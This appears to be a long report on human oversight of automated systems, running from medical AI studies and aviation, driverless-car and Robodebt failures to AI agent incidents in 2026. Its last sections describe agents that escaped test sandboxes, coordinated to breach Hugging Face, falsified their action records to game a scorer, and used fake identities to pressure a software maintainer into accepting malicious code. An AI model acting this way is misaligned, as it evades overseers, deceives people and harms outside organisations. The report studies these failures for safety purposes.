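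In a trial of 105,934 women, the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI-supported reading and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading, according to HealthDay (2026). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it did. ecancer describes the result as a 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses, but this overstates the evidence. The rates amount to roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

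There is better evidence that AI helped radiologists find cancers during screening. According to epocrates, standard reading detected 73.8 percent of cancers and AI-supported reading detected significantly more. Both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, so AI support didn't increase the rate of false alarms.

The MASAI trial also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to an earlier analysis cited in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). For every 1,000 women, that would mean about 1,120 readings instead of 2,000, so most scans had one human reader instead of two. The trial is strong evidence that a hospital can remove the second reader from most scans, but it didn't test having no human reader at all.

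Whether AI helps radiologists depends on how it is used. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others, in which seeing an algorithm's predictions didn't make professional radiologists' decisions more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information. In MASAI, radiologists saw predictions, and the scans most likely to need a second reader got one. Part of MASAI's benefit may have come from that division of labour, which also had some support in the laboratory experiments on human-AI teams.

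### Endoscopists after routine AI use

The radiologists in MASAI kept reading scans, but people who rely on AI for part of a task could get worse at doing it alone, as Bainbridge predicted. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among doctors who use colonoscopies to search for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after that change. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, HMP Global Learning Network reports, a drop of 6 percentage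 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. But all four centres adopted AI, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed that winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The researchers also stress the limits of an observational study, according to Scimex. There is also evidence against a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal".

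Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The decline appeared within a few months, which seems fast for experienced specialists to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched less carefully because they had got used to software alerting them. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance. The distinction matters because a reminder might be enough to correct a careless habit, while regaining a lost skill takes practice.

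The drop also has to be weighed against the software's benefit, since many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while using AI. If the detection rate rises by 8 points with AI, a figure chosen only for illustration, and falls by 6 points without it, a hospital would detect more adenomas overall than before it adopted AI if it used the software in more than about 43 percent of examinations. If AI were always available, the loss would matter only when it failed, but doctors would then also have the least practice at working without it. The study didn't measure whether doctors became worse at noticing growths that the AI missed, which would more directly test how well they supervise it.

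### Why some people corrected the software and others made it worse

These studies differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate a cause. Still, the differences in what people knew, what they found out afterwards and how much they practised rule out some simple explanations.

| | What they knew that the software didn't | When they could learn of a mistake | Practice without the software's help |
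|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Details of the charge, housing, officers' notes | Before the case ended, but only for people they released | Decided every case, but with the score in front of them |
| Hiring managers | Impressions from interviews and CVs | When a worker quit, but not for people they rejected | Had hired without the test before |
| Hotline workers | The call, and the correct records | After an investigation, but only if they ordered one | Had made the same decisions without a score |
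| MASAI radiologists | Probably little, since both read the same images | Up to two years later | Still read nearly every scan, with AI marks |
| Endoscopists | Probably little, since both saw the same video | Possibly years later, if a missed growth became cancer | Continued, but in fewer examinations |

Extra knowledge was not enough to make people good at overriding algorithms. Most of the judges had it and used it badly, and the hiring managers who relied on it most got the worst results. The hotline workers' knowledge was more useful because they could see the same family history that the software had misread, and that history could directly contradict a wrong score. A judge who learned that a defendant had no telephone, by contrast, had no evidence of how much that fact should count.

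An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch malfunctions should therefore let them see the original records, not only new facts that the software lacks. Adding those records to the software's display might not work as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that workers would trust such a summary and stop looking at the source, and so see the same zeros that the software used.

The missing outcome is a problem for decision-makers as well as researchers. A judge who detains too many people never learns which of them would have behaved well, so the judge can keep making the same mistake for a whole career. This may partly explain why Angelova and colleagues found no link between a judge's experience and performance. The hiring managers' mistakes were easier to discover, since half the workers left within 99 days, but these managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman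 and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback about how their hires turn out, which would cost a firm little because it already has the data.

Practice is the hardest of the three to judge. The hotline workers and the hiring managers had both made these decisions without a tool before, but the hotline workers did well when the score was wrong, while the managers overruled the test badly. Experience of working without a tool may help reviewers only if they were good at the task. The hotline will also lose this experience as staff leave. The agency could preserve some of it by hiding the score on a random sample of calls until the worker has made a provisional decision. This would keep workers in practice, measure how well they judge without the tool, and still let them use the score before deciding whether to send someone to the family's home.

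## Accident investigations

Accident investigators can reconstruct, sometimes to the second, what each person involved in a single failure saw, how long they had to act and what they were authorized to do. Workplace records show how often people correct software over thousands of decisions, but rarely why a particular correction failed.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both planes also carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision is imminent, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing's crew descended, as TCAS instructed. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb, but they followed the controller's instruction to descend.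 The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The times below come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alarm sounds at a control centre in Karlsruhe, whose staff then call Zurich eleven times without getting through |
| 103 | Last moment for an order that would keep the planes as far apart as the rules require |
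| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 35 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending because of TCAS, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller was working alone at two screens with two radio frequencies, because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning, which would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't know the warning was off. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards another airport, and went back to it once he saw the Tupolev descending. His screens didn't show TCAS instructions, so he couldn't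 see that his order contradicted one.

The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing on their TCAS display and through the window, but people can't judge distance reliably at night and at that height. When the controller's order conflicted with the TCAS instruction, the captain followed the controller. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The plane's manual prohibited manoeuvres that went against TCAS instructions, but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions.

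According to BFU, the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the same investigation's finding that the planes would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The second safeguard therefore made the outcome worse, because the two could issue opposite orders and the crew had no clear rule for choosing between them.

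The international rules had covered conflicts between TCAS and controllers, but unclearly. A letter from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2002), cites training objectives from 1997 that already called for pilots to follow TCAS if a controller disagreed. Controllers also had to stop redirecting a plane once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but this rule works only if the controller hears the report. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the agency strengthened its procedures after Überlingen and a similar near-collision over Japan in 2001. ICAO now instructs pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's order, unless doing so would endanger the plane, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the TCAS instruction.

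Giving TCAS priority makes sense because, according to FlightGlobal, controllers' radar updates more slowly and less accurately than TCAS, particularly when a plane is climbing or descending fast. TCAS also coordinates its instructions to the two crews, which a controller can't do if only one crew is listening. In this narrow case, the new rule follows Kahneman's advice to let machines make the final decision, although a pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre and can refuse a dangerous one.

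Changing the rule didn't guarantee that crews would obey it. In 2011, two planes near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

The German investigators also recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times, and that ICAO develop a way to send TCAS instructions to controllers' screens. Both changes would help controllers do their job, whereas the priority rule limits the harm if a controller makes a mistake.

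### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

TCAS only gives pilots advice, but the 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that automatically moved the plane's tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. That sensor was faulty on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

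*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), identifies a faulty sensor as the only source of data for MCAS, an automated system that could push the plane's nose down and that Boeing had not disclosed to pilots. The crew could see the nose dropping and had a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, but nothing in the cockpit identified the cause. They could raise the nose with switches on the control column, but MCAS could push it down again five seconds after they released the switches. The captain countered it more than 20 times.

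The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface, but they didn't know that this was the remedy. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* reports that the crew of the plane's previous flight had the same problem, deactivated the system and flew on manually. But they recorded the fault incompletely, and nobody fixed it.

The investigators of the Lion Air crash highlighted nine contributing factors. Their head, Nurcahyo Utomo, said that the accident might not have happened if any one of them had been absent, according to The Daily Herald's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The factors included the pilots' mistakes and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. Such assumptions predict how often people will catch a failure, but nobody has measured that rate.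 Boeing had treated the pilots as a safeguard against an MCAS failure without telling them that MCAS existed.

Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then told airlines how to respond. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same malfunction and used the cutoff switches, according to the preliminary Ethiopian report. By then the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel that moves the tail surface. They appear to have turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The crew knew more than Lion Air's pilots had, but they needed to act before the forces on the tail became too great.

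Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide that month. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time both show a problem, and can't push harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. Most of these changes reduced the machine's authority, whereas the response to Überlingen increased it. The difference is reasonable because TCAS had better information than the controller, while MCAS relied on one broken sensor.

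### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software and the employee did.

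The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake suddenly.

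Uber's car had fewer safeguards than an ordinary Volvo of the same model. Uber turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving. If the software concluded that a crash was unavoidable, it would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact, and Uber relied on the operator to do so.

The operator had full authority to brake or steer. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Video shows that the operator was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

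The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of attention that Bainbridge expected in people who watch a machine that usually works. According to Streetsblog California (2019), Uber had cut its test drivers from two per car to one five months before the crash, which made such distraction more likely to go unnoticed.

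Uber later made Volvo's warning and emergency braking available while its own software was driving, and put a second operator back in each car. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* recommends that federal regulators require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing automated cars, and that states require an application. Restoring emergency braking was probably the most dependable of these changes, because it can work even if nobody in the car is paying attention.

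### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 article of that name, Elish argues that blaming the nearest operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The idea resembles the "liability sponge" described by Crootof and colleagues, but Elish is mainly concerned with how people come to see an accident as the operator's fault.

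The Tempe crash fits the claim about blame fairly well. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) reports that prosecutors had not decided by that November whether to charge the operator. They charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody who designed the software or decided to disable the automatic emergency braking faced charges.

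The part of Elish's concept about control fits the operator less well. She had a brake pedal, probably enough time to use it, and one main duty, to watch the road, whereas the Lion Air pilots were fighting a hidden system. It would be wrong to use the concept to excuse her entirely.

Whether the operator was a moral crumple zone depends largely on how other people would have done in her place. If nearly all of Uber's operators stayed attentive for months on the same test routes, the crash was mainly one person's failure. If most of them lost focus, Uber's safety case depended on attention that people can't sustain, and another operator would eventually have hit someone. The investigators described her distraction as typical, which supports the second possibility, though one crash can't establish how common it was. They also assigned responsibility much more widely than the prosecutors did.

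Blame that first centres on one person can also spread to others. A man whose wife and two children died at Überlingen killed the controller in 2004. The controller's employer, Skyguide, accepted criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including three managers, of negligent homicide.

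### Robodebt

Unlike Uber, which kept an operator who failed to act, Australia's welfare agency removed people from most of a process that had depended on human judgement. The scheme, known as Robodebt, began in 2015. Software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records and sent out debt notices where the two didn't match. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme investigated it and reported in 2023.

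Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only an annual total. The software divided that total evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then claimed benefits for the other 13 while earning nothing. Averaging gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $13,000 of income while on benefits, even if they reported all their income correctly.

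Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under the new process, recipients were instead asked to explain the mismatch, initially within 21 days. Some had to find payslips several years old. If recipients didn't reply or couldn't produce the evidence, the software could use the average to calculate a debt.

The recipient's role resembled that of a human on the loop with a limited time to veto, but recipients lacked the knowledge and authority that role requires. They knew their own work history better than the agency did, but many didn't understand that the software was averaging their income, and some never received the letter. They could ask for a review of their own debt but could not stop the scheme.

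The agency had also shifted review work to recipients, who now spent their own time collecting evidence. This lowered c in the review formula for the agency, so its accounts would show a saving even if the total amount of work had increased.

From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals caught the error in Robodebt and overturned debts, because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The government neither appealed these decisions nor changed the method. Like the workers at the Allegheny hotline, the tribunal members corrected individual cases while the fault kept producing new ones, but the tribunal members had also explained the fault in writing.

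The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government repaid the money it had collected. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in public services and a body with the power to monitor and audit them.

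Robodebt is strong evidence against removing people who check a flawed rule, but not against automation in general. An officer ordered to accept averaged income would have produced the same debts more slowly, and software that used actual fortnightly income could have produced correct ones.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, 2025

Having a person available to check every doubtful case can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped in the street.

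Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the "fleet response" staff who handle the cars' requests. These staff can view the cars' camera feeds and give advice, but the car still does the driving. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the outage, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which in some cases delayed answers and added to congestion.

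A backlog can form suddenly even if staffing is ample on a normal day. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds per answer, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are illustrative, since Waymo has not published the real ones.

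The review formula doesn't capture this, because it treats c as the same for every review. It also assumes blocking an action is worth zero, but a car that waits in an intersection can do harm. According to San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026), stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Cars also blocked one another, so an answer to one car might not have been enough to get it moving.

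The authority reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis and at least 63 that someone had to retrieve in person. These figures show that the disruption was serious, but not how much of it the backlog caused. The backlog explanation comes from Waymo, which repeated it at a city hearing in March 2026. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have lost contact with staff altogether. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many cars each remote worker supports or how long the stalled cars blocked traffic. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much the backlog and the network failure each contributed.

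Waymo paused its service during the power cut and later gave its cars more information about outages, so they would cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also says it has trained more of its emergency hotline staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment that it is now adapting to a larger fleet.

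Requiring fewer confirmations should help if the cars were nearly always right, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that they often were. But some of those crossings may have been safe because a person answered a question. Hiring more staff would keep that protection, though a company would have to pay many people who would be idle between power cuts. Uncertain cars could also pull over, where there is room, before asking, because a slow answer does less damage when the car is out of the way.

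### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write about the occasions when every safeguard failed. Suppose an automated system malfunctions dangerously 1,000 times a year and its operators prevent harm in 990 cases. The other ten lead to accident reports, and in all ten the operator will have failed. If the operators had never prevented harm, there would be 1,000 reports, and the operator would have failed in all of those too. Someone who read only the reports could conclude that operators are useless in both cases, even though they prevented harm 99 percent of the time in the first.

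The same problem affects a common argument for driverless cars. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 to human error. Americans drove more than three trillion miles that year, or nearly 90 million miles for each death, and often avoided crashes that no database recorded. The share of deaths linked to human error therefore doesn't show that software would cause fewer.

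Investigators rarely examine successful interventions in detail. They studied the Lion Air flight whose crew switched off MCAS because the aircraft crashed on its next flight. If mechanics had replaced the faulty sensor that night, the crew's success might have remained a short entry in a maintenance log. Pilots on other flights may have dealt with other design faults that nobody has identified as part of a pattern.

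Needless interventions are at least as hard to find. A test driver who brakes for a plastic bag causes a short delay, and a controller who orders an unnecessary descent wastes some fuel. California has required companies to report how often their test drivers take over from the software, but these counts include both necessary and needless takeovers. To tell them apart, someone has to work out what the car would have done without the driver.

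Accident investigations can miss cases in which a safeguard worked. Airlines and aviation authorities partly solve this problem by monitoring ordinary flights as well as crashes. ICAO bases its confidence in TCAS partly on monitoring programmes that found many real events in which the system had improved safety. These programmes can still miss events that nobody reports.

Waymo could similarly record what each car would have done before a person answers its question. If the answer hardly ever changed the car's plan, most of the waiting in San Francisco was unnecessary. If it changed the plan at just 1% of crossings, removing the question from 7,000 crossings could lead to about 70 cases in which a car does something a person would have stopped.

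## Incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026

When Uber's test car hit a pedestrian, its driver was inside but looking at her phone. In two serious incidents in July 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems and people for days while nobody was supervising them. This makes it hard to tell whether the agents were avoiding human control. An agent evades oversight if it hides its actions from someone who could stop it, or obstructs that person. Oversight is absent if nobody is watching, or if the people who notice a problem don't see it as a reason to step in. The damage can be the same in both cases, but assigning someone to watch will help much less if the agent can deceive them.

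### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Its test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known flaw and told it to use only that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in isolated computing environments called sandboxes, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

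The agents got around this isolation through a server they needed for installing software. They used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that people had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure.

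METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, while investigating an alert about suspicious activity on its own network.

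The victim went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents had attacked it, so the incident is hard to explain as a stunt to show off powerful models. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators wondered whether incidents like this were such stunts.

### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

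| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the software server | Around this time, one team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Investigated an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
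| 7–8 July | Started a new message board and reached the internet again | Had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the breach |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |

The clearest missed opportunity came on 27 June. Investigators traced the alert to the test that caused it and found that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents hadn't fooled them, but the signs of hacking may have seemed less alarming because hacking was what the test was for.

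Staff intervened in July, repairing the server and then letting the agents back in. The repair closed the routes staff knew about, but the agents found others within about a day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time, or did not see why it mattered. Other employees had noticed it weeks earlier.

OpenAI's staff can't be credited with ending the attack either. METR found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

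### What the agents wanted

Early accounts described the breach as a search for answers. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report also describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

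METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score them. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

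Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to find the answers. But they had inferred from the research paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check the record of each agent's actions and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They hoped to learn how this check worked from files at Hugging Face.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. By this classification, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 percent. These categories overlap, since an agent might read the record of another's attempt to learn how the scorer had treated that attempt. METR did not inspect the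 classifications in detail.

METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented the check, so agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. They attacked Hugging Face largely to defeat a safeguard they had only read about. Believing in the check made them cheat more ambitiously rather than deterring them. If they had known the check was missing, they might have submitted the flags without attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have overestimated their ability.

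### What the breach shows about goals

The breach is a good example of specification gaming. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, but the score depended on producing the flag. The research model's training provides stronger evidence. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common in one of these runs.

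Ambiguous instructions do not explain the attack well, because many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope. One continued with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But an agent may be more likely to respect a limit if its instructions emphasise it. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial coding product. The tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so this comparison can't show how much the wording contributed.

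Some agents did more than maximise their own scores, volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own run but would give the others useful information. One agent got permission to try disabling the program it was supposed to attack, on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had less to lose. But other agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own task, and wrote that they wanted to help their "peers".

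OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training that rewarded agents for working together with an approved tool. If so, the reward contributed to the breach by creating a habit that the agents carried into a setting where nobody wanted it. Agents that volunteer to end their own runs also show little evidence of a drive to survive.

Without a comparison model trained on a different reward, the breach also can't show that a better reward would have prevented it.

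### Fooling a scorer and fooling a person

METR also searched the agents' records for attempts to hide from people. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained falsified entries. The falsifications METR found were small tests. Whenever the agents gave a reason for wanting to tamper, it was to trick the automated scorer.

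The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but rarely about how to avoid human attention. The strongest examples of avoiding human attention involved Hugging Face's staff. For instance, one agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding title. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

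Oversight at OpenAI was mostly absent rather than evaded. But if an employee had been checking the agents' actions, the method of falsifying records that the agents developed for the scorer could have deceived that employee too.

OpenAI's staff did not get in the agents' way until July, when they took the server offline, so the agents also had little reason to hide from them before then. The agents' lack of interest in the staff is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a supervisor who repeatedly blocked them.

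METR's investigation had its own oversight problem. Most of the approximately 1,300 records were too long for people to read, so METR delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. Its summary of the code change with the harmless title didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

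No agent alerted a human, and METR found only between three and six that considered it. Some decided reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone.

Instead, the agents asked one another for permission. One wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset and asked the others to consent or object. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. In a different case, an agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. The agents on the message board had reinvented the time-limited veto, along with its main weakness. An agent that accepts a refusal from another agent might also accept one from a person, so a simple way to contact staff could have prevented some of the harm.

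### The maintainer who refused

Later the same month, an agent did try to deceive a human reviewer. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which AISI asked seven models to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks, such as finding protected data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and disabled the developers' filters. Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The limit they crossed, leaving real people and organisations alone, was therefore one that AISI had assumed but not stated.

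AISI found 19 out-of-bounds actions of this kind in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 percent). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and reused.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. One of the project's maintainers had to approve the change, so the agent researched them and created fake identities to press for approval. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

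The maintainer was a human in the loop, and the review worked even though the agent was trying to defeat it. The maintainer probably had advantages over the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, including knowledge of the project, a stake in its safety and a good reason to distrust a stranger. Still, one refusal doesn't show how often human reviewers would catch such attempts, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

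AISI's own staff, who were on the loop, noticed much later. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these runs live. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, so the delay of about three days was in detecting the behaviour rather than in stopping the agents.

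As at OpenAI, some agents faced a task that seemed impossible. AISI had misconfigured the instructions in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole cause.

AISI also isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, the episode is weaker evidence that it is willing to deceive a real person, though the maintainer would have been in just as much danger.

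### The developers' responses

OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model on 25 July. It had previously focused on monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents. It is now extending this monitoring to training and test runs, and aims to cover every model with access to tools. The monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. OpenAI expects staff paged about a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end test runs automatically if nobody responds.

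The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule will also interrupt more harmless work, and staff who get many false alarms may learn to dismiss them before the 30 minutes are up.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents' written reasoning was very explicit, though OpenAI now knows what to look for. An alert in June had already reached people who let the test continue, so an earlier page would have helped only if its recipients had acted.

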